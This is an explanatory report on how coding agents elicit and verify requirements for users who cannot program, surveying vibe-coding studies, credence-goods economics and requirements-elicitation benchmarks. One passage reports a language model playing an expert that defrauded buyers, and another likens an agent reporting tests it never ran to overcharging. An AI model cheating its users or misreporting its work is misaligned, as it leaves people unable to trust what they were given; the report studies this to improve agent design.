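# How coding agents should serve users who cannot specify or evaluate software

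## The users, the agent and what each can judge

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software by itself over many steps, following instructions in ordinary language. Many people who now give such instructions cannot program. A non-programmer is a user with no training in software, who can judge what an application visibly does but not its code. Such a user usually cannot say in advance everything the software must do, and cannot read the code to check whether it is correct or safe. These two problems are easy to confuse because the same person has both, but they need different solutions, so an agent that treats them as one will handle at least one of them wrongly.

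### From request to running application

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, standing instructions and checks, turns that text into action. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model produce either a tool call (such as an instruction to open a file or run a command) or a reply to the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a rival agent, divides the work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, phases that blend into one another. To build a new application, the agent reads any existing files, writes the pages and the database behind them, starts the program, runs tests, reads the error messages and repeats the process.

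How a coding agent's loop ends matters a good deal for a non-programmer. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a user who asks for a "like" button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the result back for the user to check. It stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. The model judges completion by its own reading of the request, so if that reading is wrong in a way no test covers, nothing inside the loop will reveal the mistake.

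Vibe coding is making software by describing it to an AI and judging it by running it, with little or no reading of the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in February 2025, and people have used it loosely since. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem et al., 2026) reviews 266 academic and practitioner sources and arrives at two definitions. The minimum definition requires only that a person state the intent in natural language and that a language model write and revise the code. The strict definition adds that the person reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects the result mainly by how it behaves. A professional can choose any level of oversight from the strict form to careful review with tests, but only the strict form is available to a non-programmer.

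Much of what researchers know about vibe coding comes from users who can program. In *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) analysed five videos, totalling about eight and a half hours, of people thinking aloud while they worked this way. They concluded that vibe coding still requires expertise, but shifts it towards managing the model's context, scanning code quickly and sensing when to edit by hand. None of the videos featured a user without programming expertise, so they dropped a planned comparison.

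### One request and what it leaves open

Suppose a physiotherapist with her own practice asks a coding agent for "a page where patients can book and get reminders". The agent can produce something that runs, with a calendar, a form, a table of appointments and a task that sends a message the day before. But her request is underspecified, meaning that several materially different programs would satisfy it and she would accept only some of them.

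| Who can settle it | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|
| Only the owner | How late a patient may cancel, and whether a fee follows; how long a first visit lasts; whether new patients may book without a phone call |
| The agent, safely | Button layout; typeface; which database to use; how to arrange the files |
| The agent must raise it or handle it, because the owner would not think of it | Whether one patient can read another's record; whether a reminder reveals the treatment to anyone who picks up the phone; what happens when two patients take the same slot at the same moment |

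The agent should ask the user a clarifying question about the cancellation policy, meaning one that settles something her request leaves open. Only she knows the policy or can decide it. For the button layout, the agent should use a default, which is a choice it makes without asking. Asking would waste her time, since she can see the buttons and say if she wants them changed.

The privacy of the records is an implicit requirement, meaning something the software must do or prevent that the user has not stated. The cancellation rule is strictly one too, but she would notice it was missing the first time a patient cancelled ten minutes before an appointment. She could not tell by looking at a page whether it shows records to the wrong people.

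Defaults deserve suspicion because they can set policies that the owner never chose. If the agent does not ask about cancellations, the code will still do something when a patient presses "cancel", most likely allow it at any hour. A decision can also belong in a different row than it first appears to. Choosing between text messages and email for reminders affects the owner's bill, even though it looks like a technical detail.

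When the page is finished, she can run acceptance tests, which check whether the software behaves as the client wanted. She can book herself in for tomorrow and wait for the reminder, or try to cancel an hour before and see whether the page refuses. To test whether patient records are private, she could log in as one patient, change the number in the page's address, and see whether another patient's details appear. She could follow those steps if someone gave them to her, but she would be unlikely to think of them herself, and a pass would show only that this particular method doesn't expose the records.

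### Two deficits and their remedies

A user may be unable to state fully what the software must do (a deficit in specification) or to tell whether the software does it (a deficit in evaluation). Either deficit can occur without the other. A hospital's privacy officer might write a complete and exact list of rules for patient records but have no way to check that the code obeys them. A programmer building a booking page for a physiotherapist friend can read every line of code but does not know what the cancellation policy should be.

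Communication helps when the owner has trouble specifying what she wants. She knows the missing facts, or would after a moment's thought, and the agent can learn them through questions, examples, or a rough version for her to react to. Talking to her does not help when she has trouble evaluating the software, because the missing facts are in the code. An agent that asks whether it should enforce access rules on each row of the database is asking her to make a decision that only the agent can make. She will say yes or "whatever you think is best", and neither of them will learn anything. The agent can help by building the protection without being asked, testing it, and describing the result in terms of behaviour she can see for herself.

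An agent can also make the reverse mistake of trying to fix a gap in the specification with more testing. This doesn't work because the agent writes its tests from the same reading of the request as the code. A page that lets patients cancel at any hour can pass every test the agent wrote even if the user wanted a different rule.

Some items, such as patient records, need both remedies. If the agent says in one plain sentence that patients should see only their own details, the owner will agree at once, which closes the gap in specification. The gap in evaluation remains, because she still cannot tell whether the software meets that requirement.

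### What users report about checking

The best evidence on how far real users fit this picture is *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a survey of 162 people who vibe code. The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and included 54 non-developers, 54 novices with some coursework or small projects, and 54 professionals. Most questions asked them to rate their agreement with a statement from one to five.

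The groups did not differ significantly on any of six statements about code quality, such as that vibe-coded software is fragile or that it looks correct but hides deeper problems. Their median answers ranged from neutral to agreement. Non-developers are therefore not naive about the quality of the code, at least in general terms. But the statements did not mention particular dangers such as security flaws, so agreeing with them is little evidence that someone would recognise one.

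Checking habits differ with experience. About 45% of the professionals reported that they always check AI-generated code before using it, and only among the non-developers did anyone report never checking it. When an error occurs, non-developers more often prompt the model again instead of debugging (median agreement 4, against 3 for professionals). They also more often give up because they cannot understand the code (median 4, against 2).

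The other five of the seven statements about checking showed no significant difference between the groups. All three groups tended to deny running code unchecked and claimed to test or review it carefully. Fawzy and colleagues also ran a regression that added weekly hours of vibe coding, length of use and weekly hours of ordinary programming. Group membership then no longer predicted behaviour significantly, but hours of ordinary programming did, with each step up the scale associated with roughly 15% higher odds of more frequent checking. With 162 people the estimates are imprecise (the odds ratio for professionals against non-developers could lie anywhere from 0.83 to 2.34), so group may well still have some effect. The distinction hardly matters for the physiotherapist, because she is neither a developer nor practised at programming.

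The survey also bears on specification. Non-developers agreed less than the other two groups that they give the AI detailed context such as data and examples, and agreed more that they let it generate most or all of the code with little intervention. An open question asked everyone what would make AI-generated code easier and safer to use or trust. Safety, privacy and risk control was the least common of the four themes in the answers, even though the question contained the word "safer". This is roughly what one would expect if people do not think of the third row of the table above.

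All of this is self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they check. The groups are also imprecise. Of 96 respondents whom the researchers could match to a screening questionnaire from four weeks earlier, 25 (26%) had put themselves in a different group. Most of those had moved towards "novice", and only one had moved between non-developer and professional, so the comparison between those two groups is more reliable than the 26% suggests. The tools respondents used also limit the findings. Of the non-developers, 78% used ChatGPT, 6% Claude and 2% Cursor, an AI code editor, so a fair number were probably copying code out of a chat window rather than running an agent that tests its own work.

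An earlier study by the same group had more worrying results. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2025) drew 518 accounts of behaviour from 101 blogs, forum threads and articles. Of the 132 accounts that concerned quality checks, 36% described skipping them, 18% trusting the code without verification, 10% leaving the checks to the AI, and 29% careful testing or editing. They warned of a new class of vulnerable developers who can build a product but cannot debug it, and cited practitioners' reports of applications with no authentication.

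The 36% of accounts that describe skipped checks are hard to reconcile with a survey in which the typical respondent denies running unchecked code, but the two studies count different things. Bloggers write about what is striking, one article can supply several accounts, and some accounts are a journalist's remarks about other people. The true rate of skipped checks is probably between the two, though neither study observed anyone at work. When non-programmers do test and debug, they can do little more than run the application.

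### Software as a credence good

Economists call purchases like the physiotherapist's credence goods, meaning that the buyer may be unable to judge their quality even afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added this category to two existing ones: search goods, such as clothing, which a buyer can inspect before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, whose quality becomes clear in use. Car repair is the standard example of a credence good. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) lists "the provision of software programs" among its prime examples, along with medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city.

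They also note that the literature has used two definitions. In one, buyers do not know what they need but can observe how well what they get serves them. In the other, buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. These definitions match the deficits in specification and evaluation fairly closely, and a non-programmer who commissions an application has both deficits.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways an expert can fail such a buyer. Undertreatment is doing too little to fix the problem, as with the booking page that has no protection for its records. Overtreatment is doing more than the problem requires, such as replacing an engine that only needed an adjustment, or building the physiotherapist a sprawling clinic-management system when she wanted a page. Overcharging is billing for work the expert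 did not do. An agent that reports tests it never ran comes close to overcharging, whatever the user is charged.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses a version of a small model that shows what the buyer loses. A buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and a solution is worth 10 to the buyer. The thorough treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. With no rules, a selfish expert always supplies the cheap treatment, and competition drives the price down to 3. Half of all buyers then pay for a treatment that doesn't solve their problem. A buyer can expect 0.5 × (10 − 3) − 0.5 × 3 = 2, barely more than the 1.6 from staying out of the market. If the expert is liable for solving the problem, the price settles at 5, every buyer's problem is solved,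 and each buyer gains 10 − 5 = 5. With four buyers and four experts, liability raises total gains from 12 to 24.

In theory, verifiability should work as well as liability. Verifiability means that the buyer can see which treatment the expert supplied, though not whether it was the one needed. Dulleck and colleagues tested both with 936 participants and found that liability had a crucial effect and verifiability at best a minor one. Letting sellers build a reputation changed little, and competition lowered prices without raising efficiency as long as sellers were free to undertreat. For software, these results may be a reason to doubt that openness protects users. The complete source code shows what the agent did, but the physiotherapist cannot read it or use it to judge whether the agent did enough.

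Language models playing the expert in these games do not behave well by default. Erlei and Meub had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, play both sides. With no stated objective, the model playing the expert tried to defraud buyers where the rules allowed it, and repeating the game for sixteen rounds did not stop this. Instructions to care about fair shares or total welfare nearly eliminated the dishonesty, although experts given the fairness instruction overtreated more in repeated play. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) let human experts delegate to a model and choose its objective. These markets did better than markets with humans alone, but only when buyers could see the objective.

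These markets are stylised, so they are not a sound basis for estimating how often coding agents would commit fraud. Their rules reward the model for cheating, and it is not obvious that a monthly subscription does the same for an agent. More importantly, the expert in these markets always diagnoses correctly and at no cost, so undertreatment is always deliberate. A coding agent can undertreat in good faith, by leaving the records open because the question of who may read them never came up in its work. The physiotherapist cannot distinguish that from fraud, or either from a job done properly, because in all three cases patients can book and the reminders arrive. Honest intentions in the agent would protect her from fraud, but avoiding the good-faith failure depends on the agent noticing what she left out.

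## Drawing out needs the user has not stated

Software analysts were interviewing clients long before language models existed, and requirements engineering, the discipline that studies this work, has useful explanations of why clients leave things out. Most of these explanations apply unchanged to the physiotherapist. The difference is that the interviewer is now a coding agent, which can ask as many questions as its user will tolerate. Yet in one early test, six of seven leading models found fewer than a fifth of the requirements that the client had not mentioned.

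### Why clients leave things out

Researchers call much of what users leave unstated "tacit knowledge". *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, 2016) defines it as knowledge that a customer has but does not pass to the analyst, for whatever reason. It helps to separate the reasons because they call for different remedies.

Users leave some things unsaid because they seem too obvious. *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* (Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, 2013) points out that ordinary communication depends on leaving a great deal implicit, which works as long as people share an understanding of it and causes confusion when they don't. Suppose the physiotherapist's patients usually come for a course of six sessions. Every colleague she talks to knows that, so it doesn't occur to her to tell the agent.

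She cannot tell the agent other things because she is not aware of knowing them. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook note in *Requirements Engineering* (2000), their overview of the field, that experts often have a lot of knowledge they cannot reach by introspection, so their answers to an analyst may not match what they do. If the agent asks how long a follow-up visit lasts, she might say thirty minutes, while her diary shows forty for anyone who needs help getting onto the couch.

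She may also not know what software can do. A booking page could offer a cancelled slot to people on a waiting list, but she won't ask for that if she has never seen it done. This falls outside the definition above, since she has no knowledge to pass on. Some preferences also don't exist until she has something to react to. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook prefer the word "elicitation" to "capture" because "capture" suggests that the requirements already exist and an analyst only has to ask the right questions.

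### What interviews, scenarios and prototypes recover

Interviews work best on what the client can put into words, such as prices, opening hours and the cancellation policy, but they can also reveal tacit knowledge. Ferrari and colleagues ran 34 interviews between customers and analysts and concluded that ambiguities, which analysts usually regard as obstacles, often help uncover this knowledge. Suppose the physiotherapist says that "regulars" can book online. If the agent asks who counts as a regular, it may learn that she means patients she has already assessed, and that she never lets a new patient choose the length of a first visit.

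This works only if the analyst notices the ambiguity. In *Ambiguity cues in requirements elicitation interviews*, Ferrari and Gnesi (2016) warn that it is particularly dangerous for an analyst to misunderstand the customer without realizing it. *Interview review* (Ferrari and Gnesi, 2018) found that reviewing an interview afterward reveals many ambiguities that nobody caught at the time. The analysts were human, but a coding agent could copy the practice with very little effort by rereading the whole conversation before it builds anything.

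When users struggle to explain what they need, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook suggest asking about the tasks they perform now and those they might want to perform. The analyst can then follow one path through a task, called a scenario. "Tell me what happened the last time someone cancelled" is easier to answer than "what is your cancellation policy?", and it tends to bring out exceptions that a stated policy leaves out.

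They recommend prototypes, rough working versions, when the requirements are very uncertain or the analyst needs early feedback. The analyst can also combine a prototype with other techniques, such as asking the client to think aloud while using it or to answer a questionnaire about it.

Their list also includes the analysis of existing documents, which deserves attention from anyone designing an agent. An agent cannot sit in the clinic and watch, as some researchers would prefer an analyst to do, but it can ask for last month's appointment book with the names removed. The book would show that visits the physiotherapist reports as thirty minutes take forty.

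### Language models as interviewers

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) presents an interviewing chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and evaluates it in 33 interviews. The clients were mainly computer science students who read a description of a business and then played its owner. One business was a hair and nail salon that wanted appointment booking and staff scheduling, which is close to the physiotherapist's case. The other was a ski resort company with three locations.

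The researchers compared two sets of instructions. In the short set, which had three sentences, they told the model to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", but to ask only one at a time, or two on the same topic. The long set added a five-step interview procedure drawn from the literature. They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 50 transcripts of student interviews, but dropped it because it lost track of the interview's purpose and once switched language without warning.

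Korn and colleagues counted errors using a questionnaire about common interviewer mistakes, such as asking overly long questions or failing to summarise at the end. They compared the chatbot's interviews with 18 from an earlier study, conducted by students who had been trained on the same mistakes. The chatbot made about as many mistakes as the students did. With the long instructions, raters disagreed that a given mistake had occurred in 64% of ratings, against 59% with the short ones. The chatbot was more methodical than the students about prioritising features and summing up. This is a respectable result, although the comparison was with trained students, not professionals.

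The salon description contained 8 requirements and the ski description 12. With the short instructions, the chatbot drew out 60.9% of them fully and another 12.8% in part. It did somewhat worse with the long instructions, but not significantly. About 15% of its questions with the short instructions, and 10% with the long ones, raised something the client had not mentioned, such as appointment reminders or a loyalty programme. Such questions help a client who doesn't know what is possible, but Korn and colleagues observed that the chatbot's suggestions sometimes influenced where the conversation went.

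In one interview, the chatbot asked a client to walk through a booking from the first page. The client wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot supplied its own step-by-step scenario. That is a sensible way to get a stalled conversation moving, but whatever the client then agrees to is the model's idea. In another interview, a client asked what the project would cost, and the chatbot quoted a price with no basis.

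*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the students with a simulated user, a language model that plays the client, which allowed a larger and more repeatable test. It used 101 website projects from an existing benchmark. For each project, annotators wrote out the complete requirements, then an opening request that kept the core functions but left out the details. The omitted details are the implicit requirements, 632 in total and about six per project. The annotators sorted them into interaction (what users can do), content (what information appears) and style (how the site looks).

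The interviewing model has up to twenty turns, and in each one it either asks one question or ends the interview. The simulated client answers relevant questions from its list, says it doesn't care about the rest, and never volunteers anything. A second model judges whether each question reached a requirement that was still hidden.

The main measure is coverage, the share of implicit requirements that the interviewer finds. Another measure gives more credit for finding them early. A question that uncovers a new requirement on turn *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) points, and the score is the total divided by the most an interviewer could have earned in that many turns. If an interviewer asks four questions and finds two of a client's four implicit requirements, coverage is 0.5 whichever questions succeed. The second score is (1 + 0.63) / (1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43) = 0.64 if the successful questions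 come first, and 0.93 / 2.56 = 0.36 if they come last.

| Model | Average turns | Coverage | Early-finding score | Coverage when reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
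| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Longer interviews did not help by themselves. GPT-5.2 almost always used all twenty turns and found 13% of the requirements. When the models reasoned in writing before each question, all seven scored higher for finding requirements early, but coverage fell for four. DeepSeek's coverage dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 as its interviews became half as long. No model found more than 1% of the style requirements, while DeepSeek found nearly half of those about interaction and content.

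Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the exact figures are of historical interest. The design of the simulated client matters more for interpreting the results. Jin and colleagues compared it with human clients in 33 interviews and found good agreement about when to disclose a requirement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.73). Of these interviews, 15 were about a salon and 18 about skiing, the same numbers that Korn and colleagues report, so the "real users" were probably the same students playing clients. Both studies therefore involve clients who had their requirements in writing before the interview, and test whether the interviewer raises the right topics, but can't show whether it would uncover something the client knows only from habit.

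That also helps explain why 74% in one study and 32% at best in the other don't conflict. The 74% includes requirements that a talkative student may have volunteered, while the 32% counts only details that the annotators had removed from the request and that the client would not bring up. Another limit is that none of the three categories is meant for privacy or security, so an interviewer could score well without ever asking who may read the physiotherapist's patient records.

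### Guiding questions with a record of past projects

Much of the poor performance depends on how the interviewer is set up. *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested other methods in the same environment. Coverage was 0.13 with the plain instructions from the earlier test, 0.39 with the short LLMREI instructions, and 0.52 with a method that prompts the model with a list of common interviewer mistakes. A few sentences of advice can evidently triple what a model finds, which suggests that models can come up with the relevant questions but don't pursue them unprompted.

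Their own system, OntoAgent, reached 0.69. It uses a tree of requirements from earlier projects. Human experts supply the three aspects at the top level (interaction, content and style again). Each aspect is divided into dimensions such as login, search or display, and each dimension has slots for the specific details to settle. Search, for instance, has slots for filtering options and sorting rules. Each slot comes with a candidate question. A language model builds the lower levels by reading project descriptions one at a time, merging each new item into an existing one where it can.

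Before the interview, OntoAgent ranks the branches of the tree by their relevance to the client's opening request. Before each question, it re-ranks the open slots using the answers so far and asks about the top one. If the client says that visitors won't need to log in, OntoAgent removes every slot under login. After several consecutive fruitless questions about one aspect, it asks whether there is anything else under that heading and, if not, drops the whole branch.

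Jin and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The tree alone raised coverage from 0.13 to 0.41. Adding the initial ranking raised it to 0.58, re-ranking to 0.64 and pruning to 0.69. The choice of model mattered less than in the free-form interviews. With OntoAgent, six other models scored between 0.55 and 0.68, and DeepSeek V3.2, the best interviewer without it, came last.

Most of OntoAgent's advantage over the best rival method comes from style, where coverage rose from 0.17 to 0.55. The two were close on interaction (0.74 for OntoAgent against 0.70) and content (0.64 against 0.65). The gain on style is less surprising given that the top level of OntoAgent's tree has the same three categories as the test. The researchers kept the projects used to build the tree separate from those used for testing, so OntoAgent had not seen the answers, but a branch labelled "style" still leads it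 to ask about style. The result is still useful for agent design because it suggests that an agent will ask about whatever has a place in its record. A branch for "who may see what" would presumably lead it to ask about privacy, although the researchers did not test that.

A small study with people had a similar result. Six students with software engineering backgrounds played the salon and ski clients and rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 out of 7, against 5.11 for the best alternative. Because these students had studied requirements analysis, they are a poor stand-in for clients who have never heard of it.

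### Breaking a large intent into small choices

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi et al., 2026) presents a method designed for non-experts. Before any coding begins, the method produces a product requirements document, a structured description of what the software should do. In one example, a user wants a Spanish-language news site for readers in Peru and elsewhere in Latin America.

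1. The agent turns the request into a tree of topics. The five main branches are always the same: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. For the news site, the overview branch contained product positioning, market analysis and business model.
2. It takes the first unfinished topic and asks questions that the user can answer by choosing or ranking. Under positioning, it asked which readers mattered most. The user put professionals first, general readers second and politically engaged young people third, with a stated confidence of 0.8.
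3. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The first tells the agent to explain in plainer terms, the second to skip the point or try another angle.
4. When the topic is finished, the agent writes a short summary of what the user prefers and adds it to a running record.
5. It revises the rest of the tree to fit that record. After the questions on positioning, it deleted the market analysis topic altogether. Then it moves on to the next topic.
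6. When no topics remain, a model writes the document from the record, under instructions not to introduce new features.

The answers accumulate as written summaries instead of being combined by a formula, and each one shapes which questions come later. The user never has to hold the whole project in mind.

To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected material on real websites and had a language model write a requirements document for each, which they treated as what the user wanted. DeepSeek-R1 simulated the 37 test users. It received the full document and played an entrepreneur who cannot code and understands technology at about a high-school level. GPT-5 and Claude were unsuitable because they would not answer "don't know" or "don't care". On 272 sample answers, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human annotators 68% of the time, close to the 72% at which the annotators agreed with one another.

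The score is the share of the items in the target document that also appear in the one the agent produced.

| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Free-form conversation | Tree of small choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The 54% improvement reported in the abstract is Gemini's gain over free-form conversation. With Claude, the gain over letting the coding agent write the document on its own is about two percentage points. The middle column may be more useful, since it shows that for two of the three models, an unstructured conversation with the user produced a worse document than no conversation. Perhaps the model then writes up what the conversation covered and neglects the rest.

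Zhou and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from the documents. A language model judged that sites based on the tree of choices satisfied 66% of the target items, against 34% for sites based on documents written without questions. The researchers then trained a smaller model to conduct the interviews and penalised it for each "don't care". The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, or to 0.559 when the training also rewarded closeness to the target document.

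Only one real non-expert took part, a hired user who worked through ten cases. The scores rose as the interaction went on, and the user reported that the method allowed detailed control. One transcript from these sessions is less flattering. The agent was working on a tool to monitor website speed and asked what should count as "slow", offering "time to first byte" among the options. It then simplified its questions and marked a recommended answer for each. The user accepted the recommendation on two of the three. That saves effort, and the recommendations may have been good, but accepting them records the agent's defaults as the user's choices.

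The scoring also has a gap, because it gives credit for each wanted item but deducts nothing for unwanted ones. The interviewing agent is told to produce an "advanced and complete" solution, and one that answered the physiotherapist's request with a plan for a sprawling clinic-management system could score well.

### Spending a limited number of questions

*Turning Intent into Specifications*, by Wang, Han and colleagues, presents SpecBench, a benchmark that penalises unwanted additions and limits how many questions the agent may ask. It has 50 software projects and 48 simulated users who differ in technical experience, priorities and willingness to engage. Each project has 80 multiple-choice design questions, which the simulated user answers in advance. The agent sees the request and a summary of the user's past conversations about other projects, and may ask the user up to five or ten questions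 before it predicts the 80 answers. In a second task, the agent gets no list of design questions and has to write a specification, which a panel of language models marks from 1 to 5 on criteria that include coverage and precision.

With a budget of ten questions, Claude Code did better than with none in 80% of cases, Cursor CLI in 78% and Gemini CLI in 61%. These commercial coding agents ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively. Wang and colleagues describe Gemini CLI as an overconfident solo developer because it stopped asking early in 17% of runs, against 3% or less for the others. But it still asked 9.2 of its ten questions on average, so stopping early can't explain much of its weaker result. It seems to have chosen its questions badly or made poor use of the answers, since a budget of five questions improved its predictions in only half the cases.

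Claude Code and Cursor CLI did the opposite, using nearly all the questions they were allowed. This brought diminishing returns on the writing task. *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn't Code*, the team's plain-language summary, concludes that these 2026 agents lack a strategy for deciding which ambiguities matter most.

The researchers' own agent, Buddy, lists the design choices that a request leaves open and has three simulated copies of the user pick an option for each. One copy has the user's full profile, another is missing a fifth of it, and the third has no profile. If all three confidently pick the same option, Buddy adopts it, and it asks the real user only about the remaining choices. On the writing task, Buddy's specifications were about as good as those from Claude Code, which runs on the same model (4.28 against 4.24), but Buddy asked significantly fewer questions.

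The method needs a history to learn from, and a physiotherapist who opens a coding agent for the first time has none. Agreement among the three copies would then show only what the model assumes about people in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users differ fundamentally from real ones. One of their design questions, for instance, is whether a tool for auditing bias should default to "demographic parity" or "equalized odds". A language model playing a beginner will pick an option even where a real beginner might not. The researchers give the example of a user who, when asked about automated build and release tools, might reply that they don't think they use any of those things, which would use up a question without settling anything.

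### Asking about the clinic

A relevant question can still fail on answerability, which is whether the person asked can realistically supply the information. Based on the work on scenarios, the agent should instead ask about an event in the user's working life and derive the technical answer from the reply. Here are three questions a programmer might ask the physiotherapist, each with a version she could answer.

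| Technical question | Question about the clinic | What the agent can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Should cancelled appointments be soft-deleted or hard-deleted? | A patient cancels at eight for nine o'clock, for the third time this month. What do you do? | If she would charge a fee or have a word, the software must keep cancelled bookings and count them |
| Do you need role-based access control? | Who else opens your diary? If someone covers the front desk, should they see what each patient is coming in for? | How many kinds of login there are, and what each one shows |
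| Should the database enforce one booking per time slot? | Do you ever have two patients in at once, say one on the exercise bike while you treat the other? | Whether a slot holds one patient or two |

The questions in the middle column take more work to write, because the agent has to work out which events would reveal the answer. The answers also tend to include more than the agent asked for. In answer to the first question, she might mention that she rings people who are waiting for an earlier appointment, which reveals the need for a waiting list that she didn't know software could manage.

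The agent keeps its own responsibilities even when the user states a requirement. If the user says that a slot holds one patient, the agent must still make sure that two people who press "book" at the same moment don't both get it.

This approach is in some tension with the closed questions that Zhou and colleagues used. Choosing from a list is easier than describing what one does, and in their tests the closed format alone brought a modest gain. But a list includes only possibilities the agent has already identified. An open question about an event, followed by a short list if the user hesitates, seems a reasonable compromise, though none of these studies compared open and closed questions on people who can't program.

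### What a rough version reveals

Even good questions will not draw out every need. Suppose the agent asks a few questions, then builds a rough booking page with invented patients and asks the physiotherapist to enter last Tuesday's appointments, saying aloud whatever she notices. Her first patient that day was starting a course of six sessions, and she finds that she has to fill in the form six times. Her next two appointments appear back to back, with no time between them to write up her notes. Then she looks at the page as a patient would see it and finds that it offers the two o'clock slot, which she always keeps free for people in acute pain.

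She could have stated any of these needs if the agent had asked about it, but the agent had no reason to ask. An interviewer has to guess where the gap is, while a prototype lets the user find the mismatch herself, which she is much better placed to do because she knows her own working days. Entering a real day into the prototype also avoids the problem with introspection, since the forty-minute visits appear in the entries whatever she believes about their length.

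It was often expensive for human developers to build something just to get a reaction. A coding agent can build a prototype quickly and throw it away, so the case for prototypes is probably stronger now than when Nuseibeh and Easterbrook wrote, though it is largely untested. In LLMREI, ReqElicitGym, SpecBench and the oversight study, the agent gathers requirements only through words and cannot see how the client reacts to a draft. This matters most for style. OntoAgent found over half of the style requirements by asking, but its simulated client had those preferences in writing, whereas many people find out what they think of a page by looking at it.

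People react to what a prototype shows them and may not notice what is missing, and an early layout can narrow their idea of what is possible. A rough version that works may also look finished. The physiotherapist could be tempted to send the link to her patients straight away, so the agent should keep the page private, fill it with obviously fake names and tell her plainly that it is not ready for real records.

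## Detecting that a request leaves something open

An agent can only ask about a gap in a request if it notices the gap. Most of the models tested in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which used software bug reports with details removed, could not tell incomplete requests from complete ones. A coding agent that reads "send a reminder the day before" will usually pick one meaning as it writes the code, and nothing in the finished program marks that choice. Detection methods try to expose such choices before they affect the user.

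### Comparing programs written from one request

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented a method for detecting unclear requests, which later researchers still use as a point of comparison. It relies on a language model choosing its words partly at random, so that the same request can produce a different program each time. These programs tend to behave alike if the request is clear and differently if it is unclear.

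ClarifyGPT takes a request for a small piece of code and works as follows.

1. A language model writes some test inputs, including awkward ones. An ordinary program then produces many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs from the request, and ClarifyGPT runs all of them on all the inputs.
3. If the outputs are identical throughout, ClarifyGPT treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
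4. If they differ anywhere, it groups the programs by their outputs and picks one from each group.
5. The model compares these programs, works out what in the request led them apart, and writes questions about it.
6. ClarifyGPT adds the user's answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

Suppose the physiotherapist wants each patient to get a reminder "the day before", and the model writes three programs that calculate when to send it.

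| Program | Its rule | Appointment on Wednesday at 09:00 | Appointment on Monday at 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 hours earlier | Tuesday 09:00 | Sunday 14:00 |
| B | 09:00 on the previous calendar day | Tuesday 09:00 | Sunday 09:00 |
| C | 09:00 on the previous working day | Tuesday 09:00 | Friday 09:00 |

The programs produce the same result for the Wednesday appointment, so a check that tested only that appointment would classify the request as clear. They produce three different results for Monday, and comparing these shows that the request doesn't specify the time of day or what happens at weekends. The agent could then ask whether patients due on Monday should be notified on Friday or on Sunday, which the physiotherapist can answer at once.

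Checking whether programs written from the same request behave differently gives only a yes or a no. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) estimates the probability that two such programs behave differently. If ten programs fall into groups of six, three and one according to their behavior, a simple estimate is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also measures how severely the programs disagree. An agent could then treat a reminder sent two days early as a more serious difference than one with a stray space in its text.

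Mu and colleagues tested ClarifyGPT with GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, on 427 short Python exercises. The tool flagged 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. When ten people answered the questions, the share of exercises solved at the first attempt rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. All ten had at least three years' experience with Python, and their questionnaires included test cases with the expected outputs. The result is good evidence that the questions were about real gaps, but little evidence that a non-programmer could have answered them.

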